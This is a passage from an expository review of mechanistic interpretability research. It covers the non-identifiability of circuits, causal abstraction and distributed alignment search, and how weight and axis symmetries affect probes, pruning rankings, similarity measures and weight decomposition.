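That suggests how the tiny circuit works. In the isolated circuit, the head's queries and keys receive no input, so it gives every token the same weight. John appears twice in the sentence and Mary once, so the head probably lowers John's score about twice as much, leaving Mary with the higher score. In the full model, the head gives different tokens different weights. If this conjecture is right, isolating the three edges created a shortcut that the full model doesn't use.

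The edges don't act like a simple chain in the full model either. Deleting any one edge would break a chain, but the model's accuracy stays at 99.8% or higher when any one of the three is deleted. It falls to about 31% only when two are deleted.

A stricter target makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues used another search method to find circuits that only had to choose the right name, and the least similar pair overlapped by 6%. When the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34%.

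### Many circuits with one computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether structurally different circuits compute different things. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by producing D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and from a control sample that followed the tokens' natural frequencies. They searched for circuits three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. Their search method, ACDC, removes edges that have little effect on the output.

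The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, and many edges appeared in only one band's circuits, which suggested specialisation, but these edges also improved performance on the other bands. Interchange interventions between rare and common tokens also showed that the internal representations were interchangeable.

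A negative result like this could mean that the tests aren't sensitive enough to detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this by training small transformers to use two different rules, one that copies from the prompt and one that recalls a memorised answer. Their method detected the difference in the six models where direct tests had confirmed separate components for the two rules. It could also detect accuracy advantages of about one to three percentage points in the Pythia models. But there was no strong reason to expect a different copying algorithm for rare words, so these results don't rule out different algorithms on tasks with more varied inputs.

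A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers run it. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges that the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. Two circuits can therefore look equally good because of edges that neither contains.

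### The analyst's choices

Replacing one component's activation on one input has an effect with a single correct value, because the model and the intervention are both fully specified. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore treats the question about a component as identifiable and the search for a circuit as unidentifiable. Building a circuit requires measuring or estimating thousands of such effects, averaging them over inputs and deciding which edges to keep, and researchers make these choices differently.

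Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much the circuit found by a search depends on the data and the settings (*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, 2025). They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks. When they resampled the input data 100 times and repeated the search each time, the average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, where 1 means identical. With new or paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 0.8.

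Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On a task that asks for a year later than the one in the prompt, two versions of the same method applied to a Llama model produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges. The circuits had only three edges in common, although the output of each differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs.

Unlike the 85 XOR circuits, most of these circuits are imperfect. Under resampling, they disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. The researchers therefore distinguish instability, which more data or better estimates might reduce, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under resampling is at least 0.8.

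Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined what this means for people who must report findings. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. Mahale took seven choices analysts must make, such as how to disable an edge and how to score a circuit, and used only options from published software. Combining these options gave 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on the task with the two names. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers are responsible and how widely the computation is spread. Mahale registered the plan before running the main analysis.

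The rule for choosing a circuit's size found no acceptable circuit in 52.3% of the analyses. Among the remaining 7,561, two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common to late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search finds something about the model, but two analysts still can't rely on getting the same answer.

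Mahale argues that these circuits are different mechanisms because they succeed on different examples. Agreement between two circuits on which examples they got right was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Bayat Makou and colleagues' result might instead suggest that the circuits are one mechanism in different forms.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. A third of the statements came from circuits with only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. Circuits that are nearly guessing will succeed on different examples whatever the model does. The low agreement among larger circuits, which were right up to 95% of the time, is stronger evidence, but those circuits make few errors to compare. Mahale studied one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160M.

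### Is a unique explanation necessary?

Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers could respond to their XOR result by adopting stricter criteria or combining several criteria. Researchers could also accept more than one explanation, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique one.

The pragmatic reply works well as long as the explanations agree about the cases that matter. All 159 mappings of the XOR network correctly predict the outcome of every interchange intervention they were tested on. Deleting either of Chen and colleagues' two circuits lowers GPT-2's accuracy at picking the right name to about 46%, so someone who wants to disable that ability doesn't need to know which circuit is the "real" one.

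P and Q agree on every binary input, so a person who used the wrong one to predict the network's output would not find out until they tried an input such as (0.5, 0.5). Control can also have side effects. Removing either of two circuits may disable the same ability, but each circuit may contain different edges that the model needs for other tasks, and a test on one task wouldn't reveal this.

The reply also doesn't help someone who has to state how a model reached a decision, since "early layers" and "late layers" can't both be the main location. Méloux and colleagues agree that non-identifiability is a problem if the aim is understanding. They also consider the less hopeful possibility that interpretability resembles scientific fields in which several valid theories coexist, and that no unique explanation is available without further assumptions.

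## Fitting any algorithm to any network

When Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations of their XOR network, they matched each variable in an algorithm to whole neurons. In larger networks, researchers usually let a variable correspond to a direction that spans many neurons, and some let it correspond to a curved coordinate. This flexibility can reveal an algorithm that a neuron-by-neuron search would miss, but with enough flexibility, researchers can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network.

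### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. It treats the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables that depend on one another and that an experimenter can overwrite.

An alignment map determines which variables in the two models match, using an invertible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations h in new coordinates. The analyst reserves a block of these coordinates for each of the algorithm's variables and can leave the rest unassigned. To change a variable, the analyst computes φ(h) for a base input and a source input, copies the variable's block from the source to the base, and applies φ⁻¹ to return to ordinary activations. The network then finishes its run. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two agree after every such swap.

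*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself tell us where the network represents each variable. The blocks supply that part of the claim, and their meaning depends on which functions may serve as φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, compare three options:

- φ leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable needs its own group of neurons.
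- φ is a rotation, so a variable can occupy any set of perpendicular directions.
- φ is any invertible function.

Rotations are a sensible minimum for a transformer's residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary.

### Learning a rotation

Nobody can try every rotation, so Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns one by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer, an algorithm, and the number of dimensions to reserve for each variable.
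2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and multiply both hidden vectors by a rotation matrix R.
3. Copy the dimensions reserved for one variable from the source vector to the base vector.
4. Multiply by R⁻¹ and let the network finish its run.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and use its answer as the target.
6. Adjust R to bring the network's answer closer to the target, keeping the network's own weights frozen. Repeat with new pairs of inputs.

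Some swaps use several sources, one for each variable.

Their main test was a task called hierarchical equality. The input consists of four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is "true" if the pairs (w, x) and (y, z) are both equal or both unequal. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to solve it perfectly, then tried to align three algorithms that store different things along the way. These are the interchange accuracies with 16 neurons per layer and eight dimensions per variable, next to the best alignment with groups of neurons:

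| What the algorithm stores | Neurons, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 1 | Rotation, layer 2 | Rotation, layer 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 73% | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Only whether w = x | 64% | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| The object w | 50% | 52% | 53% | 51% |

Guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The natural interpretation is that the first layer stores both equalities and the later layers combine them. Geiger and colleagues also looked for a separate record of w in the directions for "w = x" and found none (51% accuracy), so the layer seems to store the relation itself.

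The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The two sentences differed in a single word, and the proposed algorithm had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". One rotation reached 100% interchange accuracy, but a second rotation split the variable's block into one part for each word, with 98% accuracy. Copying both words also copies whatever relation holds between them, so the swap works even if BERT computes the relation only in later layers. So even with a rotation, a perfect score may not show whether the network has computed a variable yet.

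### When the map does the computing

A more flexible map can itself perform a step that the network lacks. In the equality task, let e1 be +1 if the two items in the first pair are equal and −1 if they are not, and define e2 the same way for the second pair. The correct answer is then a = e1 · e2. Suppose a hidden layer holds the two numbers e1 and a, and the rest of the network outputs a. The network has already compared e1 with e2 by this layer, and it does not use e1 afterward.

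The algorithm "find e1 and e2, then compare them" should fail at this layer, and it does fail with single neurons or any rotation. But suppose φ flips the sign of the second number whenever the first is negative. Applying φ twice restores the original numbers, so it is invertible, and the new coordinates it produces are e1 and e2.

Suppose both pairs are equal in the base input, which has hidden state (1, 1), and only the second pair is equal in the source, which has hidden state (−1, −1). In the new coordinates, these states become (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from the source to the base gives (−1, 1), which φ⁻¹ maps to (−1, −1). The network then outputs −1, or "false", as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also works, because φ⁻¹ recalculates the answer each time. The alignment map therefore performs the comparison that the later layers are supposed to perform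 under the algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a similar example more constructively. It notes that one system can be divided into variables in several ways, each with its own set of possible interventions. But it warns that lax rules about mappings can lead to too many claims about what a system represents.

### The theorem

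Sutter and colleagues proved that a suitable map exists for a very wide range of networks. Given a network and any algorithm for the same task, some invertible φ makes the algorithm pass every interchange intervention, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- Every layer is input-injective, which means that two different inputs never produce the same activations.
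- Every layer is output-surjective, which means that for each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that an injective layer retains the whole input. Since only countably many activation vectors can occur and there are uncountably many real numbers, φ can assign new coordinates so that each one alone identifies the entire vector, and therefore the input. Running the algorithm on that input gives the value of every variable, so the coordinate reserved for a variable always determines its value.

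Swaps then create combinations of coordinates that no input produces. The algorithm gives an answer for each combination. Because the network is output-surjective and continuous, uncountably many activation vectors lead to this answer, and nearly all of them are unused. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to send the combination to one of these unused vectors. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting.

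The XOR network from the first section shows why injectivity matters, because its hidden layer has the same state for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose an algorithm stores x1 in that layer and later compares it with x2. If we copy x1 from the source (1, 1), the answer should be 0 for the base (0, 1) and 1 for the base (1, 0). But the two bases have the same hidden state, so the network gives the same output for both after the copy, whatever alignment map we use.

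Large networks often keep their inputs distinct. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights are injective with probability 1, ignoring rounding. They also found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to their trained equality network. Output-surjectivity is less certain, because a language model's final layer may be too narrow to make every token the top choice, though this seems rare in practice.

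Philosophers faced a version of this problem much earlier. Putnam proposed in 1967 that a physical system runs a program if some mapping from the system's states to the program's states preserves the transitions between them. Critics objected that if any mapping is allowed, almost anything runs almost any program. Chalmers replied that the mapping must also match the causal relations among the system's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard make that requirement precise with causal abstraction. The theorem implies that matching causal relations is still not enough if φ can redefine the parts arbitrarily.

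### Untrained networks that pass

A map can exist without being learnable, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They used reversible networks, whose layers can be undone exactly, for the flexible maps. For the equality task, they trained the maps on 1.28 million interventions and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

Rotations gave the same drop in deeper layers as in the table. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the drop vanished, and the algorithms that store one or both equalities scored close to 100% in every layer. So the evidence that the network combines the equalities after the first layer depends on allowing only rotations. The most complex maps also reached over 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

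Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the object w stayed near 50% with every kind of map. By the theorem, a suitable map exists, but the reversible network probably lacked the capacity to represent it. The network could fit 1,000 training interventions with over 99% accuracy, but it reached no more than 55% on the full training set.

The second task was indirect object identification, which uses sentences about John and Mary. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names follow the order "John, Mary, John" or "John, Mary, Mary". It uses this variable to choose the next name. Sutter and colleagues aligned this algorithm with the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. With random weights, models of all sizes reached 100% interchange accuracy. After training, the two smallest models still couldn't do the task, and their interchange accuracy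 was lower than with random weights.

The map needed for a good score became simpler during training. The largest model began to solve the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, including the first. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later. Rotations scored close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

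### Why success on new inputs isn't enough

Testing on new inputs may not expose a bad map. The lookup table in the proof would fail such a test, but the scores above already come from new inputs. A map trained on a million sentences doesn't have to memorise them. If the activations of a random network still carry the names and their order, the map can learn to recognise the pattern and steer the output accordingly. It can then succeed on new sentences because it has learned a general rule, even if the network hasn't.

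In the first split, no sentence appeared in both training and test data, but names could. When Sutter and colleagues made the test harder by also using different names for testing, the flexible maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, they still scored 100%, and rotations scored reasonably well. The earlier success on untrained models therefore seems to have depended on familiar names.

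Even so, generalisation can't always identify the algorithm, as a third task shows. Its input is six objects, and the answer is "true" if

(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6)

By the distributive law, this is the same as

x3 = x4 and (x1 = x2 or x5 = x6)

One algorithm stores the results of the two ANDs in the first formula. The other, the factored algorithm, stores whether x3 = x4 and the result of the OR in the second formula. Sutter and colleagues trained networks to hold one algorithm's variables in specific neurons of the second layer, so they knew the right answer in advance.

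Rotations identified the correct algorithm in both networks, where it scored about 100%. The factored algorithm scored about 75% in the network built around the two ANDs, and the two-AND algorithm scored about 65% in the factored network. With flexible maps, the gap almost disappeared in the first network and disappeared completely in the second. These maps also worked on new inputs, even when they fitted the wrong algorithm.

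### Allowing only linear maps

Those results are the best argument for restricting φ to rotations or other linear maps. A linear map can't multiply e1 by a, so it can't perform the missing comparison in the two-number example.

The restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some apparently don't. Sutter and colleagues cite studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear test could therefore reject an algorithm that the network uses. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear reading of their Pythia results, but admit they can't formally justify this preference.

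Linear maps can also overfit. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to untrained equality networks. DAS couldn't raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A wide random layer has many accidental effects that a rotation can exploit. In the Pythia experiments, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

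### Dormant pathways and parasite features

Makelov and colleagues (2024) described one way a linear intervention can mislead. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, c and d. Coordinate c is 1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but later layers don't use it. Coordinate d is 0 on every ordinary input, though changing it would affect later layers. Neither coordinate affects the output in normal use, and copying either one alone from source to base changes nothing.

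Suppose we copy the component along the diagonal between c and d from the source to the base. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), the new state is (0, 1). The difference in c has activated d, and the output may change as it would under the proposed algorithm. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, because the intervention works through a dormant pathway and not through the feature it appears to control.

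Wu and colleagues (2024) disputed the label "illusion". According to Sutter and colleagues' summary, they replied that such illusions may be artefacts of particular evaluation methods, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality. Wu and colleagues also saw nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions the network normally ignores. Geiger co-authored both the reply and the paper it answered, so this wasn't simply a dispute between supporters and critics of DAS.

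Both sides could agree on every fact about the two-coordinate example. An engineer can control the output along the diagonal, but the network does not use the diagonal to process ordinary inputs. Claims about a network's algorithm are usually about what it uses to process ordinary inputs, so Makelov and colleagues have the better case on that point.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) extended the objection to pathways that are active in normal use. Its example is a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, with an added neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Both nouns are singular, so the state is (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman". Copying the diagonal component from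 "woman" to "man" gives (0, 1), and the model now continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The model appears to contain a rule that gender determines the number of the verb.

A thorough test would reject this rule. Copying between two sentences about women changes nothing, so the model still produces "is" where the rule requires "are". But the test can't detect a spurious feature if the proposed rule agrees with the model's ordinary answers.

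Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that DAS found such parasite features in two real tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, so the evidence against pure rotations is mainly theoretical. The definition of a parasite feature also requires the two combined directions to be causally independent in normal operation, which they acknowledge is hard to define for a deep network.

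### Charging for complexity

Researchers could penalise flexible maps instead of banning them, so that a simple map with 95% accuracy might score higher than a complex one with 100%. The Pythia results offer some support for this idea, since the trained model needed a much simpler map than the untrained one.

It is difficult to decide how heavily to penalise complexity in the map between an algorithm and a network. Sutter and colleagues compare this problem to an older debate about probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the property even if the network never uses it. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or counting the bits needed to describe it, but they never agreed on a standard.

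The complexity of the map can even change which algorithm fits better. In ordinary networks trained on the six-object task, the factored algorithm scored higher with rotations, particularly in later layers. With a small one-layer reversible map, the algorithm with two ANDs came close to 100% in the second layer, while the factored algorithm never reached 100%, however wide the map. With ten-layer maps, both were nearly perfect in every layer. Sutter and colleagues hypothesize that the network may have stored the two ANDs linearly at first and non-linearly later.

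### Using untrained networks as a control

If an alignment scores 100% on a network with random weights, the same score on a trained network is weak evidence about what training produced. Running this control on a random network takes little compute, and it would have revealed the problem with the flexible maps in the Pythia experiments.

The control works less well when the trained network scores below the random one. The small Pythia models did, perhaps because late training had compressed their activations into fewer directions and made the names harder to recover. A random network can preserve its input very well, so it isn't a neutral baseline. The control also can't show which of two algorithms is right if both score much higher on the trained network than on the random one.

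### Fixing the map in advance

DAS trains the map φ on the proposed algorithm's answers, so φ itself may come to encode them. Researchers could prevent this by choosing φ from other evidence about how the network stores information, and only then testing the algorithm.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes what that evidence might look like. Sparse shift autoencoders, for example, learn coordinates from pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts. Under stated assumptions, this determines the coordinates of the concepts that vary, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method can't separate them. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, but respond differently to a magnet because only one is magnetised. They therefore want every interpretability claim to specify the quantity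 it concerns, the interventions it covers, and the alternative explanations that the evidence can't rule out.

Sun and Toneva note that several alignment maps can connect the same network and algorithm, so fixing φ in advance wouldn't guarantee a single answer. The network's weights can provide further evidence. In the two-number example, the weights show that nothing after the hidden layer uses e1, so the later layers can't be comparing e1 with e2, regardless of the interchange accuracy. In a language model, later layers use thousands of directions in the residual stream, and it is much harder to show that they don't use a particular one.

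## What each interpretability method factors out

Causal alignment gives an unreliable answer when the map is too flexible. Other interpretability methods depend on arbitrary choices of their own, and three tests make it possible to compare them:

- **Change the weights.** Reorder or rescale the neurons of an MLP, or re-express the queries, keys and values inside an attention head, so that the network computes the same function as before.
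- **Change the axes.** Rotate the whole residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.
- **Offer a rival algorithm.** Propose a second algorithm that also gives the right answers, and ask whether the method's output counts against it.

In the first two tests, a method's output can stay the same, change in a known way that we can undo, or become arbitrary. When a method works on any layer, we assume in the table that it is applied to the residual stream, or to a layer of neurons if it is a similarity measure.

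| Method | Change of weights | Change of axes | Rival algorithm | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw weight magnitudes | arbitrary | arbitrary | no verdict | Rescaling a neuron changes the size of its weights, and a rotation mixes the entries of every matrix connected to the stream. |
| Attention-head products | same | known change | no verdict | Changes inside a head cancel. A rotation R turns WqᵀWk into RWqᵀWkR⁻¹. |
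| A neuron's top-activating examples | same, once neurons are matched | same | no verdict | Positive rescaling keeps the examples in order, and a rotation cancels before the nonlinearity. Hidden symmetries can still change the order. |
| Linear probes | same | known change | no verdict | The probe's direction rotates with the stream. |
| Reading the stream through the output matrix | same | same | no verdict | The rotation of the stream cancels against the change in the matrix. |
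| Patching whole components | same | same | can reject some | A copied vector carries the same information in any coordinates, and rivals may predict different results. |
| Similarity measures | depends on the measure | same for most | no verdict | Rescaling one neuron can change the distances between responses, but a rotation can't. |
| Sparse autoencoders | same | known change, but varies with the seed | no verdict | The training objective is indifferent to rotation, but random starting values affect which directions training finds. |
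| Decomposition of weights | known change | known change, but varies with the seed | can reject some | Each component transforms with its matrix, and removing it tests whether the network relies on it. |
| Causal alignment | same | same, if the map can rotate | can reject some, but almost none with an unrestricted map | A learned rotation can undo the change of axes, but a flexible map can also supply missing steps of the algorithm. |

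### A probe that rotates with the stream

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. Suppose the activation vector h has two coordinates, and a probe with direction w = (1, −1) outputs "yes" when w·h is positive. For h = (2, 1), the sum is 1, so the probe outputs "yes".

Now rotate the stream by about 53 degrees, using the matrix R with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The state becomes (0.4, 2.2). The old probe gives 0.4 − 2.2 = −1.8, or "no", although the network behaves exactly as before. If we rotate the probe as well, its direction becomes (1.4, 0.2), and the sum is 0.56 + 0.44 = 1 again. This works for every input, because

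(Rw)ᵀRh = wᵀRᵀRh = wᵀh

A researcher who trains a new probe on the rotated activations will find this rotated direction if the training doesn't favour particular axes. A penalty on the squared length of w meets this condition because a rotation preserves length. With an L1 penalty, training might settle on a probe that makes different predictions, because the rotation changes the L1 norm, which falls from 2 to 1.6 for this probe.

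Steering vectors and probes transform differently if the axes can stretch as well as rotate. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) considers multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix A and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate. A steering vector v then becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its predictions. The two rules agree for rotations. Under the stretch A = diag(10, 1), a probe and a steering vector that both equal (1, 1) become (0.1, 1) and (10, 1), and their cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.2. The angle between a probe and a steering vector is therefore meaningful in the residual stream, but not among the values inside an attention head, which we can stretch freely.

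Linear probes can also carry over between models. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves that, under standard assumptions, two models with identical behaviour have final layers related by an invertible linear map plus a constant shift, so every linear probe on one final layer has an exact counterpart on the other.

However, a probe can't show which algorithm a network uses. In the network whose hidden layer held e1 and the final answer a, a probe could decode e1 perfectly, although nothing after that layer used it.

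### A ranking that one neuron can reverse

Suppose an engineer shrinks the XOR network by deleting the hidden neuron whose outgoing weight is smaller in magnitude. The weights are 1 for h1 and −2 for h2, so the engineer deletes h1. The remaining output, −2h2, never exceeds 0.5, so the network answers 0 for all four binary inputs and is right on two of them.

Before the engineer deleted anything, we could have multiplied h2's incoming weights and bias by 4 and divided its outgoing weight by 4. The function would be the same, but h2's outgoing weight would be −0.5, so the engineer would delete h2 instead. The remaining neuron computes OR, which is right on three of the four inputs.

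Ranking units by the product of incoming norm and outgoing weight avoids this problem, because rescaling doesn't change the product, which is 1.4 for h1 and 2.8 for h2. But deleting h1, the unit with the lower product, is worse than deleting h2, so ranking by an invariant score can still lead to the wrong deletion.

The same thing happens in practical networks. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) reports that after random rescaling, deleting the smallest weights removes a different set of weights and greatly lowers accuracy. Rescaling doesn't affect a score based on whole paths through the network. Without rescaling, the two scores lead to the same accuracy. Rescaling also changes the ranking of ReLU neurons by how much their activations vary. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) fixes this by multiplying each neuron's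 variance by the squared size of its outgoing weights.

Gradients have the problem too. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied rankings of attention heads by the size of the loss's gradient with respect to their query and key weights. Multiplying a head's query weights by c and dividing its key weights by c doesn't change its attention, but it divides the query gradient by c and multiplies the key gradient by c. If a and b are the squared sizes of the original key and query gradients, the head's squared score is

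ac² + b/c²

This has no upper limit, so we can put the heads in any order by choosing c for each one. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, Kim took two equivalent copies of a sentiment classifier and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each. The two selections differed in only four heads, but one pruned model was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, about as good as guessing.

Kim created that gap by rescaling the heads on purpose. Balancing the paired weights in eight public models took scale factors of only 0.84 to 1.08. Kim takes this as evidence that the scale is already arbitrary, but the imbalance is small, so a freshly downloaded model probably carries much less risk. Still, even Kim's mildest rescalings changed some rankings. The risk is greater for compressed models, because compression software sometimes rescales or rotates the weights before anyone computes a gradient.

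### Studying one network or comparing several

Apart from rankings like these, weight symmetry rarely causes problems when researchers analyse one fixed network, because an experiment such as patching a whole head gives the same result on every equivalent copy. Researchers who work from the weights alone can use quantities that are the same in every equivalent copy. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), for example, characterises heads by the product WqᵀWk.

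Reading the residual stream through the output matrix is similarly safe, because every layer of an ordinary transformer must use the same rotation. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) considers a hypothetical network whose stream is stretched by a different factor at each depth. A readout that only multiplies the stream by a suitable matrix still works on this network without refitting, but one that also adds a learned constant doesn't, because the constant doesn't stretch with the stream.

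The choice of axes can matter even within one network if a method treats the coordinates separately. A common way to decide how many dimensions of a layer have real structure is to shuffle each coordinate's values separately across the data and keep only the principal components whose variance exceeds that of the shuffled version. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances 3 and 1. Shuffling leaves the variances of the principal components essentially unchanged, so the largest component, with variance 3, is not kept. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, both coordinates have variance 2 and are correlated. Shuffling removes the correlation and lowers the largest component's variance from 3 to 2, so the method now keeps that component.

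Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested this procedure on five language models. In a controlled comparison, the rotation left the variances of the principal components exactly the same, but the number of selected components changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The procedure was part of a system that decided whether a text contained the evidence needed to answer a question. Rotations changed a median of 26% of those decisions, while reshuffling with a new seed changed none of the 1,200 that Karasan checked. Rotation-invariant scores were stable and separated texts with the evidence from texts without it about as well.

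Researchers comparing networks have to decide which differences to ignore. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) explains that predicting one layer from another by linear regression ignores any invertible linear map between them, while Procrustes analysis, which looks for the best rotation, ignores only rotations and reflections. CKA ignores rotations and uniform scaling.

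It is less clear whether rotation affects representational similarity analysis. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* lists the method as unaffected, but *Similarity of Neural Network Models* notes that this depends on how one compares two responses. A comparison by correlation may change because it first subtracts each response's average over the neurons, which a rotation can change.

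Some researchers train a model on the weights of many other networks, for instance to predict how accurate each one is. Such a model has to account for weight symmetry, since it shouldn't treat reordered copies of a network as different networks. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, wrote a program that reads a network's code and works out which coordinates one can reorder and which must move together. For GPT-2 small it finds 301 independent groups: one for the residual stream, two for each of the 144 heads and one for each of the 12 MLPs. The program handles only reordering, so a model that relies on it still treats two copies of a head as different if they differ by a general invertible matrix.

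### Breaking the weights into components

Sparse autoencoders divide activations into simple pieces, while weight decomposition divides the weights, assuming that a network uses only some of its machinery on any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced three requirements: the components must add up to the network's actual weights, as few as possible should be needed on each input, and each should be as simple as possible. In some experiments, the components chosen for an input also had to reproduce the network's hidden activations, because they might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation.

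Each component in that first method was as large as the whole network, which made it too expensive for anything but toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used smaller pieces. Each has the form uvᵀ, which reads one direction v from its input and writes one direction u to its output, and a weight matrix is approximately the sum of many such pieces. Training then works as follows:

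1. A helper network assigns every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input.
2. The method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while one with importance 0 can shrink by any amount.
3. Training adjusts the pieces and the helper so that the output stays close to the original network's.
4. A penalty pushes the importances towards 0.

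In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They used random reductions and also searched for the combination of reductions that did the most damage. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. When they allowed up to eight times as many pieces, the method still used about the same number, whereas sparse dictionaries of activations tend to split their features when they are made larger.

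In one attention layer, a single query piece and a single key piece, both spread over several heads, directed attention to recent tokens. Removing that query piece sharply reduced this attention, while removing others had little effect. Patching one head at a time could miss a computation that several heads share.

The method handles weight symmetries well. If we rescale a neuron or rotate the stream, each piece uvᵀ transforms along with its matrix, so the change doesn't affect the network's output even when some pieces have been removed. The exception is the penalty for pieces that don't add up to the original weights, which is computed from raw weights and so depends on the scale of the neurons. Within a piece, u and v can both change sign without changing uvᵀ. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use the average sign of a piece's activation on real text to determine whether a query piece and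 a key piece increase or decrease attention.

More freedom remains in the choice of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition with five seeds and measured how closely each piece matched its nearest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.28 for whole pieces, up from 0.01 before training, and 0.48 for the u vectors and 0.52 for the v vectors, up from about 0.13. Transcoders, which replace an MLP with sparse features, reached 0.61 to 0.81 when trained in the usual way to match each layer's activations. They reached 0.35 to 0.44 when trained to match only the final output, as the weight decomposition is. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from leaving the intermediate activations unconstrained.

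Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions. This could happen in the earlier network, where P and Q both compute XOR and N cancels one of them. If P, Q and N are separate components, P and Q both count as important when XOR is true. But if we combine P and N into one component, their contributions cancel and we can remove any fraction of it without changing the output, which leaves Q as the only mechanism. Combining Q and N instead leaves P. Both decompositions add up to the same weights, and we could choose between them only by preferring simpler components.

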